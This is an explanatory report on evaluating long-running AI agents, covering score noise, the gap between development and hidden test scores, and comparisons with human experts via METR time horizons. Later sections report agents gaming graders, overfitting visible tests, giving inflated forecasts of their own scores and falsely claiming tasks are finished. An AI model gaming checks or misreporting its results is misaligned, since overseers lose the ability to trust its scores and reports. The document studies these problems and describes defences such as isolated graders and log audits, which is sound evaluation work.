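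In the published run, Astra scored 47.2 and Hy4-Preview 45.2. The difference between one run of each agent has a standard deviation of √(2.5² + 4.4²), or about 5 points. If the two were equally good, one would still beat the other by 2 points or more about 70% of the time. With this much noise, running each agent once can reliably rank two agents only if they are at least about 10 points apart. Eight of the agents scored between 39.3 and 49.2, so their order is mostly uncertain. The 10-point threshold is rough because three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well.

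Claude Sonnet 5.5's lead over the agents from other companies is easier to trust. Liu and colleagues bootstrapped over tasks and estimated it at 13.4 points or more, too large for run-to-run noise to plausibly explain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol was 0.1 to 18.2 points. That lead is less secure than it looks, because the interval accounts only for the choice of tasks and would be wider if it included variation between runs.

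More tasks reduce this noise but don't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The same agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The variation remained even when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, and Bjarnason and colleagues conclude some of these may be noise.

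### Consistency across problems

An agent can get the same result every time it repeats a task and still perform very unevenly across tasks. On ALE-Bench, the benchmark built from AtCoder's contests, Imajuku and colleagues used two overall measures that give different results for uneven agents. *Average performance* is the mean over all problems, and the *rating* is the number AtCoder uses to rank its human contestants. After four hours of refinement per problem, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2,104, in the top 11.8% of people, but its average performance of 1,520 was only in the top 22.3%. The gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top 15.7% by rating and the top 36.8% by average performance.

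The distribution of o4-mini-high's results explains the difference:

| | Problems with performance of at least 1,600 | Problems with performance of at least 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| People rated 2,050 to 2,150 | 56.2% | 4.0% |
| People rated 1,600 to 1,700 | 33.9% | not reported |

The model had outstanding results slightly more often than people with a similar rating, but good results much less often. It had good results about as often as people rated around 450 points lower.

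AtCoder designed its rating to reward high performances without punishing low ones. This encourages people to try risky ideas and to take part even when they don't expect to do well. Suppose a simplified version of such a rating is a weighted average of a contestant's four results, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from best to worst. Someone who scores 1,500 in all four contests gets a rating of 1,500. Someone who scores 2,400, 1,600, 1,200 and 800 has the same unweighted average, but a rating of 1,920.

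In the one-shot results on ALE-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower average than o4-mini-high (832 against 841) but a much higher rating (1,373 against 1,194). Gemini reached 1,600 on two of the 40 problems and fell below 400 on seven, while o4-mini-high never reached 1,600 and fell below 400 on three.

A rating also depends on how many contests it covers, because each contest is another chance at a high result. o4-mini-high's average performance was only about 100 points lower on the 10-problem subset than on all 40 problems, but its rating was about 700 points lower, at 1,386. The subset rating also ranked it lower among people than its average performance did. For comparing AI systems, Imajuku and colleagues recommend average performance, together with the share of problems on which performance exceeds each of several thresholds.

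AtCoder's performance scale adjusts for difficulty, but most benchmarks have no human results to compare with. On those benchmarks, a wide spread of scores may only mean that some tasks are harder than others, or that the evaluators set some ceilings too high. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting the average score of all tested agents on each task, then measuring how evenly each agent's results are spread around zero.

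Results by type of task are often more useful than any single measure of spread. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had similar averages on Thinkingbox (66.5% and 65.4%), but Opus 5's scores ranged from 50.0% on hotel and travel bookings to 80.7% on retail, while GPT-5.4's ranged from 54.6% to 76.3%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 68.6% of the retail tasks but only 8.3% of the car insurance tasks, so an insurer that tested it only on retail tasks would have greatly overestimated its performance on insurance.

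### Whether reliability has kept up with average success

The broadest study of reliability over time is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks: 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web searches and work with files. Their measure of consistency between runs is the average over tasks of

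(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs score only 0.36.

Average success rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, and how well agents predict their own success. Consistency between runs remained low for all models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and varies more in which one it uses.

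The consistency measure gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task. With only five runs, luck also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would average 0.2 instead of 0. This doesn't affect comparisons between models that all ran five times, but the figures can't be compared with those from a study that used twenty runs. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so readers should use the later version. They tested one harness per benchmark, and other harnesses could give different results.

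Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found a closer link between accuracy and consistency. They ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five times each on tasks reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate model was also the most consistent. However, the models succeeded in 93% of runs on average, which leaves little room for inconsistency. The result shows that consistency catches up with accuracy once a type of task becomes easy, which Rabanser and colleagues also accept. On tasks of medium difficulty, one can still change without the other.

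Average score and consistency can move in opposite directions. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra had a lower average than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but a pass^20 more than twice as high. That is one pair of models on one benchmark, but it suggests that the slow progress up to mid-2026 may not hold for every newer model.

Pass^k lags behind average success partly because of arithmetic. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, raising that chance from 50% to 70% raises pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed, only from 0.4% to 6%. Raising it from 90% to 99% raises pass^8 from 43% to 92%. Pass^k therefore improves mostly after average success is already high, even when the agent improves steadily. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate sets a similar but milder requirement for reliability.

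All of these studies used much shorter tasks than long iterative tests do. The results of Cole and colleagues give a rough measure of consistency on long tasks, because the difference between the best of eight runs and the mean reflects the spread between runs. From Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the mean rose from 29.1 to 54.6, while this difference fell only from 16.5 to 13.7 points. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, the mean rose from 24.1 to 32.8 and the difference stayed at about 18 points. The newer models typically score much higher than their predecessors, but their scores still vary almost as much from run to run.

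## Checking that the improvement is real

An agent that revises its work for hours usually keeps only the changes that raise its development score. Some of those changes make the solution better, but others only suit the cases that the agent can test. To tell them apart, an evaluator can save versions of the work during the run and grade them on hidden cases too. The table shows an invented example.

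| Hour | Development score | Hidden score | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| 4 | 55 | 49 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| 8 | 71 | 46 | 25 |

Between hours 2 and 4, most of the gain carries over to the hidden cases. Over the next four hours, the development score rises another 16 points while the hidden score falls by 3. The development scores available to the agent show steady progress throughout, so anyone relying on them alone would miss the drop in the hidden score.

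### How feedback leads an agent to fit the test

An agent can fit its code to the tests without cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests that each covered a single feature. Hidden tests combined the same features and required nothing beyond the written specification. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that a join had produced.

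Nearly all the agents got close to full marks on the visible tests, whatever they scored on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for bigger programs, and more rounds of search did not reliably close it. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on a C compiler. They call it a "reward hacking gap", but that name is misleading for most of it, because when they read the programs they found few deliberate exploits and many ordinary failures to make the parts work together.

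Other evidence is more reassuring. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw only their score on a validation set, which is the development score here. Their scores on separate hidden data stayed close to it throughout. The agents did just as well when told only whether each new model had beaten the best so far.

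A standard result in statistics helps explain this. Suppose each case has a score between 0 and 1, there are n development cases, and the feedback could have led the agent to any of N solutions. Then, with probability 1 − δ, every one of those solutions has a development score within

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

of its true average on new cases from the same source. More feedback increases N and loosens the limit, while more cases tighten it. With yes-or-no feedback on 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement. With 5,000 development cases, and a δ of 0.05 divided over seven checkpoints, the limit is 4.7 points out of 100. With 100 cases it would be 33 points. Detailed feedback on a handful of cases therefore leaves much more room for fitting than coarse feedback on thousands. The formula gives a worst case, and it offers no protection if the hidden cases come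 from a different source.

Bertran and colleagues also made their agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. To detect this without hidden data, the researchers gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens, and checked whether it could reproduce the validation result. The fresh agent fell short on all 38 overfitted checkpoints and on only 6 of the other 64. The check suits work that can be described in a few words, such as a recipe for training a model, but it probably would not work for a large program.

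Revision can make a solution more general. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on inventing better machine-learning methods and includes one unfamiliar setting in each task. For most models, the performance gap between the familiar and unfamiliar settings shrank from the first proposal to the final submission.

### The deployment gap in OWE-Bench

Cole and colleagues measured the deployment gap on 21 of their 26 engineering tasks by grading the final work on the provided cases as well as the hidden ones. They left out four forecasting tasks, in which the agent submits predictions for the hidden cases, and one graphics-chip task that would have cost too much to grade again. Across fourteen models, work scored on average 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones (95% confidence interval 16.0 to 19.3).

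The gap depends on how the two sets of cases are related:

| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come from the same source as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | 0.0 and 54.3 |
| Come with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 10.3 and 34.9 |
| Differ from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | −2.6 and 69.9 |

A few tasks account for much of these averages. Seven of the nine same-source tasks have an average gap of about 2 points. The other two have gaps of 54.3 points, for compressing a record of database changes, and 25.1 points, for speeding up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices. In the MicroPython attempts that the researchers analysed, GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of speeding up the interpreter that runs all programs. In the last group, two tasks have gaps of 67 and 70 points because they require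 methods that work on new machines or in new regions. Without those two tasks, the average gap over the whole benchmark is 12 points.

A gap doesn't prove that an agent has overfitted, because the hidden cases may be harder. One way to check is to grade a fixed reference solution on both sets. Cole and colleagues did this for the concrete-building task, using the best-known designs as the reference. The gap for six models was 0.107 larger than for those designs, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. About half of the excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

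On software tasks, the provided cases often missed complete failures. Of 896 attempts, 134 passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

Thirteen of the fourteen models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, so grading on the provided cases would have left most of the ranking unchanged. Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher and would have risen from eighth place to fifth. On two tasks about reconstructing machine parts, Argon came first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones.

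### Agents' forecasts of their own scores

An agent could still be useful if it knew its work would do worse on new cases. Cole and colleagues tested this by giving each model the log of its own finished run and asking it to forecast the hidden score. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by 21 points on average (18 to 25). The smallest average error was 13 points and the largest, Argon's, was 40. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time, but only 55% did.

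Most of the error came from overestimating how well the work would carry over to deployment. The models predicted a deployment gap of 5.5 points. Even on 14 tasks where they predicted their development scores closely, they predicted a gap of 7 points, but the actual gap was 20. The prompt had included a warning that the hidden cases might differ and a request to name the main risk.

These forecasts were made after the run, from a single reading of the log, so an agent might judge its work differently while it still has its tools. But the estimates agents wrote during their runs were even less accurate, at 25 points too high. In half the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalise, and the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated as the rest.

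More checking doesn't solve this if the checks resemble the cases the agent already has. GPT-6.1 Sol's programs for reconstructing machine parts compare each part they build with the original drawing or scan. When the researchers disabled those comparisons, the reward fell by 0.258 on new parts (the hidden set) and by nearly twice as much, 0.469, on the parts the agent had been given (the development set).

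### Choosing the best of several attempts

A development score can be much too high and still show which of two attempts is better. In the comparison by Cole and colleagues described earlier, picking one of eight attempts by its development score gained 6.4 points over a random pick, about half of what perfect selection would gain. It helped on 20 of the 21 tasks, although the benefit varied by field:

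| Field | Gain in hidden score | Share of the possible gain | Average deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 10.4 | 71% | 13.0 |
| Machine learning | 6.9 | 71% | 15.2 |
| Scientific computing | 2.9 | 48% | 22.4 |
| Software engineering | 4.9 | 34% | 20.1 |

On aircraft design, choosing attempts by development score achieved 83% of the possible gain, even though the scores were 13 points too high. In general, however, this method worked less well on tasks where the gap was larger (rank correlation −0.81). On the task of finding faults in new machines, every attempt had a perfect development score, so the scores could not be used to rank them. Choosing by the models' own forecasts worked slightly less well, achieving 41% of the possible gain compared with 50% for development scores on the same attempts.

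The researchers repeated the test on new flight conditions and new buildings, and choosing by development score again clearly beat choosing at random. On the 16 new buildings, it even beat choosing by the original hidden score. Hidden scores also depend partly on luck, so the result of picking the top scorer on one set of hidden cases overstates what anyone could achieve on the next set.

Selection is less reliable when the same development cases are used both to guide the search and to make the final choice. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning research, cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of Kaggle competitions. In those experiments, choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain comes from hindsight. *AIRA_2* also attributes it to agents gaming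 the scores they reported and to the use of one validation set for both search and final selection. If there are enough cases, the agent or harness can set some aside and use them only for the final choice.

### What happened in one more hour

The experiment described earlier, which gave new runs an extra hour to improve 192 finished solutions, also tested whether agents can recognise a real improvement. Cole and colleagues continued each solution twice, in two sets of runs. The first set got a neutral instruction to improve the work and produced the average gain of half a point. The second set also got an instruction to compare every change with the current version on the provided cases, hold some cases back where possible, and resubmit the original if nothing proved better.

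| Result after one more hour | Neutral instruction | Instruction to validate |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted the original unchanged | 3% | 18% |
| Hidden score improved | 54% | 35% |
| Hidden score got worse | 25% | 23% |

(In the remaining runs, the score changed too little to count.) The instruction made the agents measure their work and keep the original more often, but average hidden scores were practically the same, with a difference of −0.1 points (−1.8 to 1.7). Validation prevented most of Claude Opus 5.5's loss on the task of arranging functions in memory, but it also lost some of the gains elsewhere.

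Validation didn't help more because even careful testing on the provided cases would usually have missed a decline in the hidden score. Of the 384 continuations, 92 ended with a lower hidden score, and in 80 of those the development score had held steady or risen. Some of the declines on the building task may be noise from the grader, but the pattern was similar on the memory task, which has an exact grader.

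The development score was also capped, and each of Sol's starting solutions for the memory task had already reached the maximum, so the official score could not show whether a change was an improvement. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the uncapped score as well.

### Claims of progress that the results do not support

Agents also misread their results during a run, and then build on the mistake. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 119 existing runs. They used a language model to find what the agent had concluded from each experiment, and a program to check that every quotation was in the log. They could compare those conclusions with recorded results for two benchmarks: the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to train a small language model faster, and Chip-Bench, where they improve hardware designs.

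The table covers 310 speedrun experiments and 150 from Chip-Bench. The rows group experiments by what the agent concluded. "Real" is the share of each group that beat the run's best result so far, and "built on" is the share that a later experiment modified or extended.

| The agent's conclusion | Speedrun: real | Speedrun: built on | Chip-Bench: real | Chip-Bench: built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
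| Improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

When a speedrun agent concluded that an experiment was an improvement, it was right 16% of the time by this measure. These conclusions were still somewhat informative, because only 1% of the experiments that agents dismissed had set a new best. On Chip-Bench, agents' conclusions were almost uninformative. Experiments they called improvements set a new best 29% of the time, compared with 31% for experiments they didn't comment on.

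On the speedrun, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that was not real. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noise, because rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. An agent could have avoided many of these errors by running its starting configuration a few times and ignoring any gain within the spread of those results.

The definition of a real improvement is strict. An agent that compared a change with an older version may have been right that the change helped, even though the run already had a better result. With this much noise, though, some of the "real" gains were probably luck. The recorded results come from only six speedrun runs and ten Chip-Bench runs.

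Agents can be equally hasty in claiming that a whole task is finished. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, where a false claim only sends the agent back to work, Li and colleagues found that 92% of these claims came from runs that never passed. This figure exaggerates the problem because 83% of all runs never passed, and a failing run can produce dozens of claims while a successful one needs only one correct claim.

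GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol first claimed to be finished after a median of 7 and 8 minutes, although Astra's successful runs took a median of 24 minutes. Hunyuan hy4, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often waited 1.5 to 2.5 hours, and averaged between 3 and 14 claims per unsolved task. An early claim carries little penalty in this harness and the reply gives the agent useful information, so some early claims may be closer to requests for a check than firm beliefs. Claiming early would be much more harmful if the first claim ended the work.

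### Gaming the grader

Sometimes an agent raises its score without doing the intended work. Cole and colleagues had language models review the log of every OWE-Bench trial, then checked each finding by hand. They found attempts to game the score in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%), including attempts that failed or that the agent reversed. Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3%. No attempt to interfere with the grader raised a score. Eight other attempts earned some reward, which the researchers set to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and left the rankings unchanged.

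Other benchmarks are much more prone to misleading scores. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. They called a score misleading if the log showed that the agent earned credit through a shortcut or the grader rewarded invalid work. The share of misleading scores ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on Frontier Science, where agents often found the published solution instead of working it out themselves. Many of the agents' actions were ordinary and broke no explicit rule, but a score earned by finding an answer doesn't measure the ability to derive it.

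AUTOLAB, which supplied many of the results in earlier sections, did almost as badly. Shao and colleagues judged that 24 of its 36 tasks had given misleading scores. They audited only one log per task, so the rate may differ for other models and runs, but it is still a reason to be cautious about small differences between models on AUTOLAB. For five other sets of results, the auditors looked only at logs that already seemed suspicious, so those rates don't measure how common the problem is. In five cases where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1.

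Over a long run with many submissions, an agent has more chances to raise its score without real improvement. It can learn a little more about the grader from each result, get a lucky score if the grader is noisy, or find a weakness by accident. If the harness keeps the highest score, one flawed result is enough to replace legitimate work. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure later replaced it with a program that gamed the visible tests, passing 97% of them but none of the hidden ones.

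The most effective protection in these studies was to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. Cole and colleagues graded the work on a separate system with a clean copy of the checking code, so an agent's changes to its own copy had no effect. Isolation doesn't help when the feedback reveals too much. *EdgeBench* restricted the feedback, as described earlier, but acknowledges that this will not stop every attempt to game the score.

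Automated audits can find most of the remaining cases, but people still need to read the flagged logs. The auditors of PostTrainBench, a benchmark on training language models, judged 11 runs to be cheating. An automated audit by Shi and colleagues flagged 10 of these and 13 others, partly because it applied broader rules. On 53 logs that people had labelled, 94% of the flags from Shao and colleagues' tool were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the misleading cases.

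### A checklist of symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The development score rises while the hidden score stays flat or falls | The agent is fitting the cases it can test | Report the hidden score over time. Provide more varied development cases and less detailed feedback. |
| A fixed reference solution also scores worse on the hidden cases | The hidden cases are harder or different | Report how much larger the agent's gap is than the reference solution's gap. |
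| One model has a much larger gap than the others | That model fits visible cases more closely | Rank models by hidden score only, and read some of that model's solutions. |
| Many attempts get the maximum development score | The provided cases are too easy, or the score has a cap | Add harder cases or report the score without the cap. |
| The agent reports gains smaller than the difference between repeated runs | Noise | Repeat the starting version several times and ignore gains within its normal spread. |
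| The best of many submissions scores far above the average | Luck, or fitting to the grader | Grade the chosen version again on cases that played no part in choosing it. |
| The agent claims to be finished within minutes | Poor judgment, or an attempt to get feedback | Record the first claim and the score at that moment. |
| The score suddenly jumps | A real discovery, a faulty grader or gaming | Read the solution and the log, then grade it again on new cases with a clean copy of the grader. |
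| The agent's forecast is far above its hidden score | Its own tests resemble the provided cases | Have someone else design tests for conditions that the provided cases leave out. |

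## Comparing agents with people

An agent's score of 60 out of 100 doesn't show whether a skilled person would have scored 30 or 90. ALE-Bench could rank agents against contestants because people had already competed on the same problems, but most evaluators have to recruit people themselves. They can then compare people and agents on the same task, given equal time or money. They can also measure each task's difficulty by how long people take to do it.

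### Plotting scores against time and money

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, compared people and agents directly on seven machine-learning research tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. (Nobody worked on one solution for 32 hours. The longest budget combines several separate attempts.)

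Those agents are long out of date, but an evaluator who tested only at two hours would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only at 32 hours. Ratios like these can also mislead when the starting solution scores 0. A person who has spent two hours reading the code may still be close to 0, so almost any working improvement of an agent's will look many times better.

Spending matters as well as time, because an agent may use expensive computing while a person mostly costs wages. In July 2026, METR proposed plotting scores against total spending, including the cost of experiments. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and a person would make the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

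METR tried this on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then started agents from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and let spending pass $10,000. The logs for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed steady progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the estimated human price, $3,000 buys a 1.2% improvement, so even the best agent was ahead of people only for gains of about that size.

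The human price is very uncertain. If the true figure were $5,000 per 1%, an agent that stalled at 1.2% would have a horizon of $6,000 instead of $3,000 for the same work. Comparisons between agents are safer, since a wrong human price shifts all their horizons in the same direction. The agents' costs are also uncertain, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs and METR thinks its harness used them wastefully.

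METR suggests that even if an agent beats a person at a cost of $1,000, running it twice would not double the gain, because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once the first run has found them, a second run has little left to find, while a person can still make progress. The result therefore depends on the starting point. A recent record may already include the improvements that agents find easily, while an agent that starts from an old record may reuse later records it saw in training.

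An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent, which may no longer happen on many tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. When an agent is ahead at every budget, the evaluator can compare the cost of each further 1% improvement.

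### People working with agents

A comparison between an agent and an unaided person leaves out people who use agents, who are becoming hard to exclude from studies. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025. It began a larger study that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, concluded that the new data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. When developers ran several agents at once, it was hard to tell how long each task took.

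METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active human time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

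"The same result in 4.4 hours" is clearer than a comparison of final scores such as "20% more points", which depends on how the evaluator set up the scale. But the ratio of 1.8 compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one adds to a person working alone. It also comes from one task and one level of performance, and might differ at an easier or harder level. Active human time presumably excludes periods when only the model was working, which favours a model that can do more unattended.

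### How the time horizon works

Comparing agents with people on the same tasks gives a separate result for each task. METR's time horizon combines the results of many pass/fail tasks into one figure: the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate.

1. Time skilled people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times of 1 and 4 hours, that is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses an estimate.

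2. Run the agent six times on each task, up to a token and time limit, and check the logs for cheating.

3. Fit a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve, to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve is

   ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

   The parameter a reflects how capable the agent is, and b determines how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles.

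4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is 2^((a − ln 4)/b), because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1.

The table shows an invented agent with one task of each length. Both parameters come out at about 0.98 when t is in hours.

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 95% |
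| 30 minutes | 5 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 73% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 27% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 12% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 5% |

The 50% horizon is 2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 45 minutes. A real evaluation uses far more tasks and reduces the weight of large groups of similar ones.

This calculation doesn't include the agent's own working time, so a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can usefully keep working for two hours, or that it would stop improving after that. METR attributes much of agents' speed to writing code in one go instead of revising it. A model could have a long time horizon and still be poor at the repeated refinement that iterative tests measure.

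The horizon also doesn't mark the task length below which it is safe to hand over work. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its current tasks. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

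### Results up to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The best models at the time had 50% horizons of around 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's earlier version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

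In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks differ.

METR also looked at work that computers cannot easily grade. The models are improving there too, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks on which they did badly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check code or mathematics at once. It is harder to apply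 to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, where success is difficult to define and may take months to confirm.

Even for code, an automatic check can miss part of what people want. METR's *Notes* summarise a study which found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the tests. Results also vary greatly by subject. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

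### How precise the horizons are

Time horizons became less certain as they grew, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models. The table shows estimates from early 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
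| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from a larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026. Of the 228 tasks in that set, 31 take people at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The harder tasks in the November update address this problem.

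Kwa agrees that the figures are imprecise and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. He mainly argues that the trend covers such a wide range of horizons, from seconds to hours, that a twofold error at any point hardly changes it. This argument is stronger for the long-run trend than for recent years. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the one since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

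The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

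Doubling times are more reliable because an error that affects every task equally cancels out. If people really need twice as long for all the tasks, every model's horizon doubles and the trend keeps its slope. But an error that grows with task length changes the slope. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, but the tasks METR rated at 16 hours really take 8. Horizons then doubled only three times, and the true doubling time is a third longer. Such an error is possible because METR relies most on estimates for its longest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test a related bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

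Another criticism, made in *How to game the METR plot*, is that the logistic formula almost guarantees an exponential trend, since each additional task that a new model solves moves its horizon further along a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) partly answer this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one, which predicted held-out results better. They do not dispute the exponential growth, and point out that the fit does not use release dates.

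However, they found that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI barely rises with human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed that range long ago, so this affects the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. It is a separate question whether the relationship stays regular for tasks that take people several days, and timing people on such tasks is expensive.

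### Different incentives and ways of working

People and agents can work under different conditions even when they have the same instructions. METR's contractors start without knowing the project, so they need longer than an employee who works on it every day. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Its contractors are skilled, but Kwa expects top engineers, such as those at AI companies, to be faster.

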